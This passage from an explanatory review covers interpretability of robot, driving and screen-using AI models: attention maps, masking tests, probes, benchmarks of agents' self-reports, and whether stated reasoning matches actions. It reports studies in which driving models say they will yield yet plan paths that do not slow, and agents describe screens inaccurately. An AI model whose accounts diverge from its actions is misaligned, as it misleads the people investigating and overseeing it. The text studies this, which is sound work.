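| Sky | 0.05 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

The full command is 0.69. The van gets three times as much attention as Molly, but masking her has ten times the effect. An investigator with only the attention map would think the car braked for the van.

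This is the main objection to attention maps. The weights describe how much the network collects from each part of the image, but the effect on the command also depends on what it collects and what later layers do with it. In this example, multiplying each weight by the gradient of the command with respect to that weight would give exactly the masking scores, because the command is a simple sum. Real networks have many layers, so the two usually agree only approximately.

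Having many layers also causes a second problem. The patches exchange information with each other before the action tokens collect any, so the van's token may already contain information about Molly, who is standing next to it. A bright spot on the van would then show where the network got the information, even though the information was about Molly.

Masking can also mislead. Suppose two cameras both show Molly, and the car brakes if either one shows her. Hiding her from one camera changes nothing, so each view scores zero when tested separately. Random masks partly solve this because some of them hide her in both views at once.

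Similar disagreements occur in real models. *Making Foresight Actionable* (2026) examined robot models that predict future video and derive actions from it. The models' attention maps usually showed roughly where the robot's hands were. But in one example, when the researchers replaced parts of the model's internal representation with average values, a person in the background influenced the action most. When they used zeros instead, the entire background appeared to matter. *STAR* (2026) describes a method that steers a robot's actions by changing the model's internal activations. The attention maps look much the same before and after the change, and the share of attention on the object the robot is handling is also similar. Two runs with nearly identical attention maps may therefore have computed different things.

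### Testing a heat map

Researchers debated whether attention weights explain the output of text classifiers before the same question arose for robots. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) showed that very different attention weights could often give almost the same output. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) replied that constructing such weights separately for each example doesn't show that a trained model would arrive at them. It also argued that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what one expects of an explanation. An investigator who wants to know what caused an action expects a lot of one, and so needs to test the attention map against the model's behaviour.

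In a *deletion test*, the researcher removes regions in order of their scores, starting with the highest. If the scores are right, the action should change early. An *insertion test* starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the regions back in the same order, so the original action should return early. In the braking example, the results are:

| Regions removed or added | Deletion, attention order | Deletion, masking order | Insertion, attention order | Insertion, masking order |
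|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Ranking regions by their masking scores does better on both tests, but this is partly circular, because those scores already measure the effect of removing a region. A fairer test would fill the removed regions with something different from the fill used to compute the scores.

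Another test replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers and draws the map again. If the map explains what the network learned, it should change drastically. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues found that some popular methods produced nearly the same map, because they mainly traced the edges in the image. Such a map can outline Molly even if the network can't recognise a pedestrian.

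Zhang and colleagues tested whether heat maps change when actions do. They altered irrelevant parts of the image in three ways and compared the change in the map with the change in the robot's action. The two changes had correlations of 0.78, 0.64 and 0.72 for their masking scores, and 0.64, 0.49 and 0.56 for attention. Attention did clearly worse, though the test favours masking because masking scores are calculated from changes in the action.

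They also measured how much of the highest-scoring area lay on things that should not matter, such as walls, reflections and objects unrelated to the task. Across 41 simulated tasks, the success rate tended to be lower when this share was larger (correlation −0.77). This suggests that the scores reflect something real about the model, although hard tasks could also cause both the failures and the scattered scores.

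### VLA-Trace's heat maps and interventions

Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, compared attention maps with direct interventions in several robot models, mainly π0.5 and the older OpenVLA. They used simulated tabletop tasks, for which the simulator can mark exactly which patches show the robot and the relevant objects. If $M$ is that set of patches, $\bar A_j$ is the average attention from the action tokens to patch $j$, and $H$ is the tenth of patches with the most attention, then

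$$\text{Mass} = \frac{\sum_{j\in M}\bar A_j}{\sum_j \bar A_j}, \qquad \text{IoU}_{90} = \frac{|H\cap M|}{|H\cup M|}$$

Mass is the share of attention that falls on the right area. IoU (intersection over union) measures how well the brightest patches match that area's outline. The hit rate is how often the single brightest patch lies inside the area.

| Measure, for robot and objects together | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
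|---|---|---|
| Mass | 59% | 63% |
| IoU | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Hit rate | 96% | 63% |

The IoU values understate how well the attention is placed, because $H$ contains only about 26 of the grid's 256 patches. If the robot and objects cover 77 patches, even perfectly placed attention scores only 26/77, or 0.34. The maps also followed the tasks over time. When the instruction was to turn on a stove and put a moka pot on it, attention moved from the stove to the pot.

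From the hit rates, one might guess that OpenVLA's actions depend more on what the action tokens read from the image. Shi and colleagues tested this by blocking particular connections, setting their attention weights to zero while the robot worked. These are the average success rates over four sets of tasks:

| Connection blocked | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| From image to action | 23.4% | 1.0% |
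| From text to action | 0.0% | 83.1% |

π0.5 has the lower hit rate but fails almost completely without the direct connection to the image. OpenVLA keeps a third of its successes. Its text tokens come after the image and can collect visual information before the model computes an action, so some of what the camera captured apparently reaches the action through the text. When Shi and colleagues also cut off the image at that earlier stage, OpenVLA failed every time. An attention map from the action tokens to the image leaves out this indirect route.

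On the longest tasks, blocking π0.5's access to the words of the instruction while it generated actions lowered its performance by 7.5 percentage points. Blocking its access to two formatting tokens, which mark the start of the text and a line break, lowered it by 36 points. The network may use these formatting tokens to store information unrelated to their meaning.

Shi and colleagues then hid parts of the image itself. The drops in success rate below are in percentage points, from averages of 69.5% for OpenVLA and 86.6% for π0.5. These baselines differ from those in the blocking experiment, so drops from the two experiments can't be compared directly.

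| What they hid, and how | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Target objects, in the background colour | 48 | 76 |
| Gripper, in the background colour | 52 | 53 |
| Gripper, in black | 9 | 7 |
| Whole robot, in the background colour | 69 | 56 |
| Whole robot, in black | 66 | 14 |

The result depends heavily on the colour used to mask the gripper. A gripper masked in black still has a visible outline, so the model can tell where it is. Masking it in the background colour removes the outline too. Someone who used only black masks would conclude that π0.5 hardly needs to see its gripper, but would conclude the opposite after using only the background colour. Together, the results suggest that π0.5 needs the gripper's position much more than its detailed appearance.

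Masking also reveals a difference between OpenVLA and π0.5, two models with similar heat maps. Both direct roughly 60% of their attention to the robot and objects, but when the whole robot is blacked out, OpenVLA almost always fails, while π0.5's success rate drops by only 14 points. Blacking out the background lowers the two models' success rates by 25 to 30 points, although much of the background has no obvious bearing on the task.

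### Attribution for a robot that follows directions

A robot walking through a building may act on something it passed several steps ago. If the instruction is "walk past the pool table, then stop in front of the television", the television may appear most clearly in an earlier frame, and other stored frames may still show the pool table. Yao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Navigation Decisions*, found that existing heat maps barely changed as a robot moved from one part of its instruction to the next. With one method, maps from different stages had an average similarity of 96.8%, where 100% means the same pattern. Maps this similar can't explain why the robot acted differently at each stage.

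Their own method scores each pair of an instruction word $i$ and an image patch $j$ in every frame the model receives:

$$M_t(i,j) = \sum_{l,h} \alpha_{l,h}\left[A_{l,h,t}(i,j)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial A_{l,h,t}(i,j)}\right]_+$$

$F$ is the model's score for the action it chose, and $l$ and $h$ number the layers and the parallel attention calculations. $\alpha_{l,h}$ weights each calculation by its sensitivity, and $[\;]_+$ replaces negative results with zero. A word and patch pair scores highly if the word attends strongly to the patch and more attention would have raised the chosen action's score.

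The method then estimates which part of the instruction each frame relates to. It gives more weight to earlier frames that relate to the same part as the current one, and filters out isolated bright spots. This reduced the similarity between stages to 57.4%.

To test whether the maps identify what the robot used, Yao and colleagues hide the highlighted regions and measure how much less likely the chosen action $a^*$ becomes. Hiding anything may disturb the model, so they subtract the average effect of random masks:

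$$\Delta_{\text{corr}} = \Delta_{\text{highlighted}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\Delta_{\text{random},r}, \qquad \Delta = \log q_{\text{clean}}(a^*) - \log q_{\text{masked}}(a^*)$$

Suppose the robot has an 80% probability of stopping. Hiding the highlighted television reduces this to 40%, and random masks reduce it to 70%. The natural logarithm of the probability falls by 0.69 when the television is hidden and by 0.13 with random masks. The corrected score is the difference, 0.56.

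The new method scored 0.32 on one benchmark, compared with 0.18 for the best older method, but was only slightly ahead on a second, at 0.285 against 0.278. It had a clearer lead on both benchmarks in highlighting objects related to the instruction. However, that measure can give the wrong map a higher score. If the robot turned because of a mirror that the instruction never mentions, a faithful map should highlight the mirror, which would lower its score.

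Yao and colleagues used their maps to diagnose three wrong turns:

| What the robot should have done | What it did | What the map highlighted | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go through the right doorway, then cross the hallway | Turned left | The later part about the hallway | It moved on to the next part too early |
| Pass the stove on the way into the dining room | Turned towards the stove | "Stove" more than "passing by" | It found the landmark but neglected the verb |
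| Turn right at the living room and enter | Went forward | "Kitchen", from the previous part | It took in only part of the current step |

All three hypotheses are plausible and could be tested by counterfactual replay. For example, if the robot turned left because it was already following the hallway clause, deleting that clause should make it choose the doorway more often. Yao and colleagues don't describe these tests for the three cases. The general results show that hiding highlighted regions tends to matter, but this is weaker evidence than a replay would give about why the robot made a particular wrong turn.

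### When the brightest patch is the click

Some screen-reading models use attention to choose where to click. GUI-Actor adds a special token to its output, calculates that token's attention to every patch of the screenshot, and clicks the patch with the most attention. The objection that attention may not decide the action therefore doesn't apply to GUI-Actor.

The error rate is therefore also the rate at which the peak lands outside the target. *V2P* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger version of GUI-Actor hits the right element in 44.6% of cases on ScreenSpot-Pro, the test of professional software, so its peak misses in about 55%. On an easier test with mostly large buttons, it misses in about 8%. GPT-6 Astra misses far less often, so these rates are a poor guide to current commercial agents.

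Chen and colleagues found that attention in such maps commonly either leaked to unrelated parts of the screen or spread evenly over the target and drifted to its edge. GUI-Actor's training rewarded attention anywhere inside the target's box and did not specifically penalise attention elsewhere. V2P adds that penalty and makes it largest for the patches that draw the most attention away from the target. It also trains the model to form a smooth peak of attention at the centre of the element, with a narrower peak for smaller elements.

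With the same training data, V2P reduced the miss rate on ScreenSpot-Pro from about 55% to 47.5%. Chen and colleagues examined 182 cases that V2P corrected. GUI-Actor's attention had gone to the background in 92 of them and had failed to distinguish the centre from the edge in 65. Accuracy on small elements rose only from 17.5% to 23.8%.

V2P's attention sometimes peaked sharply on the wrong icon, one that resembled the target but had a different function. Chen and colleagues took attention scattered across the screen as a sign of low confidence. An investigator can use the attention map to see whether the agent had one clear candidate or several, but the map does not explain why it chose the wrong icon. In *Look Where You're Told*, Kim, Chen and colleagues likewise criticise attention-based clicking because it offers few ways to check what the learned attention reflects.

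Many other agents write out coordinates as text, and their attention shows less precisely where they will click. *MVP* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses attention only to choose promising parts of a screenshot. The model then predicts coordinates from each part, and the program clicks in the middle of the densest cluster of predictions.

### A hazard the model registers but does not avoid

A driving model can register an obstacle and still plan a path into it. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied this in Alpamayo-1.5, a VLA that writes out some reasoning and then plans the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds. They asked separately whether information about the obstacle is present inside the model, whether changing the obstacle changes the plan, and whether the model can produce a safe plan at all.

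To answer the first question, they built pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except for a stationary obstacle in the car's lane. They then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts whether the obstacle is there from the model's internal activations alone. The probe reached an AUC of 0.998, which means that, given one scene with an obstacle and one without, it would score the scene with the obstacle higher 99.8% of the time.

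Yet 58.1% of the planned paths ran into the obstacle. When the obstacle was 8 to 12 metres away, they did so in every scene. Some of these collisions were unavoidable, since a car or truck at 8 metres left too little room to stop. At that distance the model usually braked almost to a standstill, but too late.

In a second experiment, the model kept replanning as it approached the car ahead. In 24 scenes, that car stopped and the model had to brake to avoid hitting it. The model slowed by about 2 metres per second but still hit the car in 13 of the 24 scenes. When the car ahead kept driving, there was no contact in any scene. The stopped car therefore influenced the plan, but much too weakly to prevent these collisions.

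The car's own speed explains part of this. The model receives a record of the car's recent motion. Cercola and colleagues removed the model's inputs one at a time and measured how far the planned path moved forwards or backwards. Removing the motion record moved it about ten times as far as blanking the cameras, and swapping the written reasoning had even less effect. The cameras mattered considerably more for steering.

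Some dependence on speed is sensible, because a fast car will normally travel further in 6.4 seconds than a slow one. But an obstacle should override this, and here it often didn't. Training may encourage this dependence. Human drivers rarely drive at speed towards a stationary obstacle in their lane, so their data contain few moments when continuing at about the same speed is badly wrong.

Cercola and colleagues also examined 273 real driving scenes, in which the planned distance had a correlation of 0.645 with speed and 0.009 with distance to the obstacle. This is weaker evidence than the simulations, because most of the obstacles were cars parked at the kerb and none required braking, so even a good driver's plan might show little connection with their distance.

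To find out whether the model could have braked, the researchers left its weights unchanged and intervened while it generated the path. Alpamayo-1.5 starts with random noise and refines it into a path over several steps. At each step, they nudged the path away from positions beyond a safe stopping point, which they calculated from the obstacle's exact location. The share of paths that ran into the obstacle fell from 58.1% to 14.5%, and all the remaining collisions were at 8 metres. In the 24 scenes with a stopping car, collisions fell from 13 to zero. The part of the model that generates paths could therefore produce paths that brake safely.

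The probe's result is limited evidence that the model recognised the hazard. A probe can extract information that the network itself never uses, as Cercola and colleagues acknowledge. This one also learned to tell an obstacle from an empty road, which is easier than recognising that a car ahead has stopped. New probes trained in a more realistic simulator were better at telling vehicles from empty road than stopped cars from moving ones. In some of the failures, the network may therefore have detected a car without clearly detecting that it was stationary. All the hazards were artificial, so the collision rates are not estimates of how often such failures happen on real roads.

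### Detection, attention and use

An investigator of Molly's crash could train a probe to look for pedestrians in the car's network, draw an attention map, and run a counterfactual replay without her. Each would answer a different question, and the answers could combine in several ways:

| Probe finds a pedestrian | Attention peaks on Molly | Removing her changes the braking | Likely explanation |
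|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | The network registered her, but other information, such as the car's speed, determined the braking |
| Yes | No | Yes | Information about her reached the action by a route that the map doesn't show |
| No | Yes | No | The network collected information from her position, but may not have recognised a person there |
| No | No | Yes | The network registered her as something other than a pedestrian, or the edit left a trace that it reacted to |

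In the first row, the makers should repair the step between the representation and the plan, as in Cercola and colleagues' experiment. In the third row, they should check what the network learned about pedestrians and whether the pedestrian was clear enough in the delivered input.

Probes and attention maps require access to the network's internal activations, and probes also require many labelled examples. Masking, like other forms of replay, requires neither. An outside investigator is therefore more likely to be able to test whether Molly affected the braking than whether the network had recognised her as a person.

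## Whether agents describe accurately what they see

An investigator who can't inspect a network's activations may still be able to ask the agent what it saw. If Molly's car could answer "a child, 20 metres ahead", nobody would need a probe to find out whether it had recognised her. Such answers are useful only if they are accurate, so researchers compare them with the scene. This comparison doesn't show whether the reported details influenced the action.

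### Descriptions, answers and fields

In *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation*, Cheng and Li (2026) give models a street image and ask them to describe the scene, say whether something such as a pedestrian is visible, and say whether it is safe to proceed.

A free description shows what a model mentions without prompting, but omissions are hard to interpret. If an agent at a checkout writes "the order form is complete", it may have missed the ticked subscription box or not thought it worth mentioning. Descriptions are also hard to score. Cheng and Li search them for keywords, which might miss the pedestrian in "someone is stepping off the kerb". A direct question gets a clear answer but can give away information. For example, "Is the subscription box ticked?" implies that the page has such a box.

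Structured fields make the agent answer the same questions at every step, which makes reports easier to compare, but the agent may fill in a field with a default answer. In *BD-HazardVLM*, Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues (2026) had three small open models fill in eight fields about 500 road images from Bangladesh. The models were right about whether a hazard was present in 88.0% to 89.2% of images, about the same as if they had always answered "yes", since 89.0% of the images contained a hazard. One model rated severity correctly in 61.2% of images but recognised none of the 58 most severe cases. Two fields covered whether the scene might lead a model to make unsupported claims. The models almost never answered yes to these, although human annotators had marked more than half the images this way. A field for the agent's doubts may therefore be of little use.

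### Reports made at the time and afterwards

Many computer-using agents write a short "thought" before each action, while the screenshot is still in the model's input. Later inputs may omit that screenshot. For example, the agent in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026) receives the current screenshot and at most the three before it.

An investigator can restore the old screenshot and ask the agent again, but the agent then reads the image afresh, and the question may draw its attention to something it ignored the first time. In Anthropic's replays, for example, copies of Mythos 5 judged most replies to be real when asked directly, although the model had rarely identified them as real during the incident.

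Hindsight can also affect later reports. If a model's context shows that the order included a subscription, the model may describe the box as ticked, whatever it registered at the time. Text written before the click is therefore better evidence of how the model first read the box, even if a later answer is more detailed.

### HalluClear's four perception errors

Researchers call a model's false or unsupported statements *hallucinations*. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *HalluClear*, examined failures of computer-using agents, mostly on phone tasks, and sorted them into four types of reasoning error and four types of perception error:

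| Perception error | What the agent gets wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Screen state | The condition of the screen as a whole | Three digits of a PIN are already entered, but the agent thinks it still has to type the third |
| Element existence | Whether something is there | The agent tries to click a back arrow in a corner that contains no arrow |
| Element attribute | What an element looks like, does or responds to | The agent clicks a button when it should drag a slider to adjust the tint |
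| Element relation | Where elements are relative to each other | The agent can't find the calendar slot where the "8pm" row meets the "Sunday, May 5th" column |

Some errors could fit two types. If an agent fails to notice that a page is still loading, the loading icon only indicates the screen's state, because clicking it changes nothing. Jin and colleagues normally count a misread play button as an attribute error, because clicking the button does change the state.

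Overlooked elements also count as attribute errors, on the grounds that agents usually come across the element but misinterpret it. The "existence" type therefore covers only elements the agent invented. An investigator who wants to know how often agents miss a ticked box would have to look among the attribute errors.

The categories also cover more than descriptions. One agent correctly stated that it would click "Continue listening", then clicked an empty area. HalluClear classifies this as a relation error, although the agent had named the right button. Conversely, it ignores false descriptions that the agent corrects or that don't affect its decision. This follows from its formal definition, which concerns actions. An action $a$ is hallucinated if

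$$\pi(a \mid s) > \pi(a^* \mid s) \quad\text{and}\quad Q(s,a^*) - Q(s,a) > \delta$$

Here $s$ is the information the agent has received, $\pi$ is the probability it assigns to an action, and $a^*$ is the best action given that information. $Q$ is the expected result of taking an action and then acting as well as possible afterward, and $\delta$ is a tolerance. The agent is not at fault for missing what its input didn't show. Since nobody can calculate the best action exactly, human experts with the same information judge what the agent should have done.

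Three AI models then judged the output of three small agents on a set of error-prone tasks. The table gives the percentage of outputs with any of the eight error types:

| Agent | Judged by Gemini 3 | Judged by Seed 1.8 | Judged by Qwen3-VL | After extra training, judged by Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.5% | 56.6% | 56.7% | 25.0% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 54.5% | 39.0% | 41.8% | 21.3% |
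| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41.3% | 38.5% | 40.2% | 21.7% |

The agents are older and much smaller than current commercial ones, and the tasks were chosen to cause errors, so these rates don't show how often agents misread screens in normal use. Qwen2.5-VL's perception errors most often concerned relations between elements. UI-TARS made fewer perception errors but more often ignored the instruction for the current step.

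The extra training taught the agents to describe the screen's layout, state and key elements before deciding what to do. Fine-tuning reduced Qwen2.5-VL's error rate to 39.2% without this structure and to 29.3% with it. The structure also made the agent relate the screen to its goal and check its answer, so the lower error rate may not be due to the description alone.

Jin and colleagues labelled a set of examples themselves and tested the judges on them. In 89.8% of cases, Gemini 3 agreed with the researchers on whether there was an error, compared with 78.7% for Seed 1.8 and 76.0% for Qwen3-VL. When the judges also had to name the type of error, agreement fell to 81.4%, 68.8% and 60.0%.

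Even these figures may be too high. An example could have up to three labels, and a judge needed to name only one of them. The annotators also sometimes added a label after seeing judges choose it, if they all agreed it was reasonable. Seed 1.8 agreed with one annotator 84.0% of the time about whether there was an error, but with another only 62.4% of the time. The second annotator may have had harder examples or applied different standards.

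### Misreadings in the agent's own words

Choi and colleagues studied failures of an agent based on GPT-5.4 mini. They had an AI judge look for evidence that the agent had misread the screen, such as a statement that an image was selected when the screenshot showed a selected text box. The judge had to find a mismatch between the screen and what the agent's words or actions implied about it, so a failed task was not enough on its own.

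By this standard, the agent misread the screen at least once in 73.1% of 316 desktop tasks. It completed 18.3% of the tasks, and the judge labelled only failures, so roughly nine in ten failed tasks contained a misreading. Because one misreading was enough to count a task, the agent may have misread only a small share of screens. If each task had 20 independent steps, a 6.4% chance of misreading each screen would produce the same 73.1%.

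On another benchmark, which scores each action separately on stored screenshots, the judge found misreadings behind 45.1% of all actions. This rate isn't directly comparable with the 6.4%, because this benchmark counts a single action as a failure if it differs materially from the recorded one.

The method misses errors that don't show in the agent's words or actions, and misreadings in tasks that succeeded anyway. It could also overcount, since a judge looking for the cause of a failure may read too much into a careless phrase. Choi and colleagues report no human check of the labels.

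They also tested whether images from earlier runs of similar tasks help. Unlike the agent's own old screenshots, which may contain facts it needs, these images show how someone previously used the software.

| Stored images the agent receives | Tasks with a misread screen | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 18.3% |
| Full screenshots | 69.6% | 20.4% |
| Cropped images | 68.3% | 25.8% |
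| Cropped images matched to the current subtask, plus error recovery | 32.3% | 27.2% |

With 316 tasks, the small improvement from full screenshots could be chance. Full screenshots also came with more missed clicks, in 36.1% of tasks rather than 27.5%. Cropping the images to the area an earlier action had changed made little further difference to misreadings.

The large drop came with the full method, and Choi and colleagues attribute it to choosing images that match the current subtask. But the full method also included a separate model that checked each proposed action and blocked it if the agent seemed to be in an error state. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two, so some or even most of the improvement may have come from the checks.

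### Checking a report against the screen

Software can check some statements without using another model to interpret the image. *ProBench* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the interface tree, a phone's structured list of on-screen elements, to work out what an agent clicked. After each click, a program finds the smallest clickable element that contains the click's coordinates and reads its text and description. If both are empty, it uses the element's internal name, such as "filter_icon", and any descriptions of the parts inside it.

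The tree can be incomplete or wrong, so ProBench can instead have an AI model compare the screenshots before and after a click and write down what changed. An AI evaluator then receives these notes and the final screenshot. The notes matter for tasks such as finding the cheapest pair of goggles, because the final screen may not show whether the agent sorted the results by price.

Human reviewers agreed with the evaluator's verdict on 89.7% of such tasks when it had the tree and 94.1% when it had the paired screenshots. They agreed on 96.0% of the tasks that it could judge from the final screenshot alone. The first two figures would fit 61 and 64 correct verdicts out of 68 tasks, so the difference between the tree and the screenshots may be only three tasks.

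ProBench checks what agents did, but the same evidence can test what they write:

| The agent's statement | Where to check | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| "The subscription box is empty" | The box's state in the interface tree or page structure | The website may not have updated the entry |
| "The search field is active" | The input focus in the tree | Screenshots may look almost the same either way |
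| "I opened the filter menu" | Screenshots before and after the click | The menu may open after the second screenshot |
| "The photo shows a black cartridge" | The screenshot | The tree may contain no description of the photo |

An automatic check should be able to return "can't tell" as well as "true" and "false", because a box with no entry in the tree may still be on the screen. The check should also use evidence from the moment the agent observed the page.

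### When the checking model is wrong

Yang and colleagues found that several agents kept clicking a search field that was already active, because the screen had hardly changed after the first click. A model that compares screenshots from before and after the click could easily miss the change too.

Some checkers compare a model's descriptions with one another without seeing the image. Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems*, had the older open model LLaVA list the road users in each street image five times. GPT-4o then compared the first list with the other four and accepted it if the others mostly agreed with it. This can catch random inventions, but if LLaVA overlooks the same cyclist every time, the lists agree and the error goes undetected.

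In their test, GPT-4o accepted only 57 of the 690 lists that the researchers counted as correct. But they report elsewhere that just 7.8% of LLaVA's lists for 1,000 images matched the scene exactly. The two results evidently use different standards of correctness, so the first is weak evidence of how often such a checker rejects accurate reports.

A judge may also favour models similar to itself. In *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), a version of GPT-5 scored how well models understood hazards around autonomous ships. The best OpenAI model scored 0.866 out of 1 and the best model from another company 0.768. OpenAI's models may really have been better, but the result would be more convincing if human experts or an unrelated judge had given similar scores.

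### Hazards in the home

*GuardianBench* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that might control household robots notice when an ordinary instruction would be dangerous. One image shows a candle, a coffee table and a windowsill with curtains nearby. Lighting the candle on the table is safe, but putting the lit candle on the windowsill could start a fire. The models had to describe what they perceived, state relevant knowledge, make a prediction, and then answer "safe" or "unsafe".

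Across the 13 models in the main comparison, the average model recognised 30.1% of the unsafe instructions and accepted 88.1% of the safe ones. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking recognised 47.8% of the unsafe instructions, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 31.9% and GPT-5.2 recognised 16.8%, though all three models are now old.

Half of the instructions in the test were unsafe, which would be unusual in a home. If only 50 in 1,000 were unsafe, the same error rates would produce about 35 missed hazards and 113 false alarms.

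These rates measure the final verdicts, not the descriptions. Lu and colleagues also examined the models' written reasons and traced most errors to a failure to connect the relevant details with the instruction. A model could mention the curtains but not consider what the candle would do to them, so its description would be accurate but omit the hazard.

Expectations can also lead agents to invent objects. *HEAL* (2025) gave household agents scene information that omitted objects their task required. One model still included a missing washing machine in its goal, but correctly left out missing soap.

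### Road users left out or invented

Mahawatta Dona and colleagues also compared models' lists of road users and traffic lights with lists compiled by people. They used 1,000 daytime images from a car's front camera in Boston. A model had to name every relevant object on the road, repeating "car" for each car. If $G$ is the correct list and $L$ the model's, its error rate for an image is

$$\frac{|L\setminus G| + |G\setminus L|}{|G\cup L|}$$

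The error rate is the number of invented and overlooked objects divided by the number of objects in the scene or on the model's list, counting repeats. Suppose a scene contains two cars, a pedestrian and a bicycle, but the model lists a car, a pedestrian and a bus. It has overlooked a car and the bicycle and invented the bus, which makes three errors among five objects, or 60%.

| Result for 1,000 images | LLaVA | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 |
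|---|---|---|---|
| Completely correct lists | 7.8% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| Average error rate | 73.3% | 50.8% | 41.0% |
| Overlooked objects | 2,862 | 2,123 | 1,591 |
| Invented objects | 1,418 | 154 | 252 |

GPT-4.5 missed about six objects for every one it invented, and GPT-4o missed about 14. A list of objects from models like these is therefore better evidence that something was there than that the road was clear. The instruction to leave out anything that wasn't clearly visible may have contributed to this pattern. The totals also count a distant car the same as a pedestrian directly ahead. All three models are well behind current ones, so the absolute numbers are probably out of date.

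Accuracy also depends on how detailed a report is. For Indian road scenes, *RoadscapesQA* (2026) found hallucinations in 50.8% to 61.6% of object descriptions, but in only 6% to 7% of two models' descriptions of the general surroundings. A report may therefore describe a busy market street correctly but be wrong about which way a rickshaw is facing.

Occasionally a model gets the whole scene wrong. In an example from *RiskCueBench* (2026), a car slides out of control on snow, but a Gemini model describes an ordinary city junction with working traffic lights and a yellow taxi. The benchmark classifies this as a perceptual error. In a real investigation, such a large mismatch would be a reason to check first whether the model had received the right video.

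## Whether the description explains the action

A driving model can describe a hazard correctly and then plan a path as if the hazard weren't there. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to add a cyclist to a street scene. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would yield, but its planned path steered without slowing down.

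A model can also act correctly for a reason its description leaves out. Suppose a car stops at a red light and its model outputs "stop for the red light", but the car was responding to the brake lights of the car ahead. The light was red and stopping was right, but an investigator who accepted the explanation would wrongly expect the car to stop at the next red light with no car in front of it.

### How a reasoning model produces text and a path

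NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the design that Alpamayo-1.5 also uses. A language model receives the camera images and a record of the car's recent motion, and writes a sentence such as "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk". A separate network, the path decoder, then refines random noise into a 6.4-second path. At each refinement step, it can use what the language model computed for the images, the motion record and the sentence.

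If $x$ is the images and motion record, $c$ the sentence and $a$ the path, the model's output follows

$$p(c, a \mid x) = p(c \mid x)\; p(a \mid c, x)$$

The sentence comes first, so it can influence the path. But the decoder also has $x$. If the scene alone is enough to predict the path, the decoder can learn to ignore the sentence, in which case $p(a \mid c, x)$ equals $p(a \mid x)$. The decoder also uses the activations at the words' positions rather than the words themselves, and these activations may carry information about the scene that the words leave out.

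The training data don't force the path and the explanation to agree either. The paths come from recorded drives, while the explanations come from human annotators or GPT-5. They watched the video, saw what the car did next, and wrote a plausible reason using only what was visible beforehand, without asking the driver. The model therefore learns to imitate both a driver and someone else's explanation of that driver's actions.

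NVIDIA added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many outputs and is trained to produce more like those that score well. Part of the score measured agreement between the sentence and the path. NVIDIA reports that this training improved agreement by 37%, but the decoder can still produce a path that does not match the sentence.

### Editing the text, editing the image

Researchers test the link between description and action in two ways. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues used both in October 2026 in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*.

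In a text edit, the images stay the same and the researchers replace the model's sentence before it computes a path. For example, they change "nudge left" because a truck blocks the right side into "nudge right" because a truck blocks the left. If the path moves to the right, the sentence can steer it. Any change of wording may disturb the model a little, so they also try a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtract its effect:

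$$\Delta = D(a_{\text{edited}}, a_{\text{original}}) - D(a_{\text{paraphrase}}, a_{\text{original}})$$

$D$ is the average distance between matching points on two paths. If the false sentence moves the path by 0.8 metres and the paraphrase moves it by 0.2, the change of meaning accounts for the remaining 0.6 metres. For scale, the researchers measure how far the path moves when they blank the cameras. If it moves 3 metres, changing the meaning has 20% of the effect of blanking the cameras.

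In an image edit, the researchers remove an object that the model cited, then have the model write a new sentence and plan a new path. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 had written that it would nudge right because a stopped truck blocked the left side of its lane. With the truck removed, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right. The edit changed the sentence, but neither the edit nor the new decision changed the planned path much.

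In all the edited scenes, the removed object no longer appeared in the models' sentences. The new paths did not always match the new sentences, although Manalu and colleagues judged this by eye and give no rate. Even if the sentence and path both change appropriately, the path may depend directly on the image rather than on the sentence, so editing the image can't replace editing the text.

### Four models, five text edits

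Manalu and colleagues edited the text of four driving models. The table gives each edit's effect as a percentage of the effect of blanking the cameras, calculated from their average distances. ORION was tested on a different set of scenes from the other three models.

| Edit | AutoVLA | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the text | 26% | 7% | 7% | 0% |
| Replace it with meaningless characters | 17% | 8% | 1% | 3% |
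| Insert a decision from another scene | 4% | 1% | 2% | 14% |
| Rewrite the decision as a different one | 10% | −1% | 15% | 19% |
| Contradict the decision with a fixed template | 1% | 4% | 3% | 18% |

The paths of AutoVLA and ORION changed more when the text was missing than when it was false. When the text called for a different action, ORION's path changed no more than it did after a paraphrase. These models seem to need some text in its usual place, but its meaning has little effect on the path.

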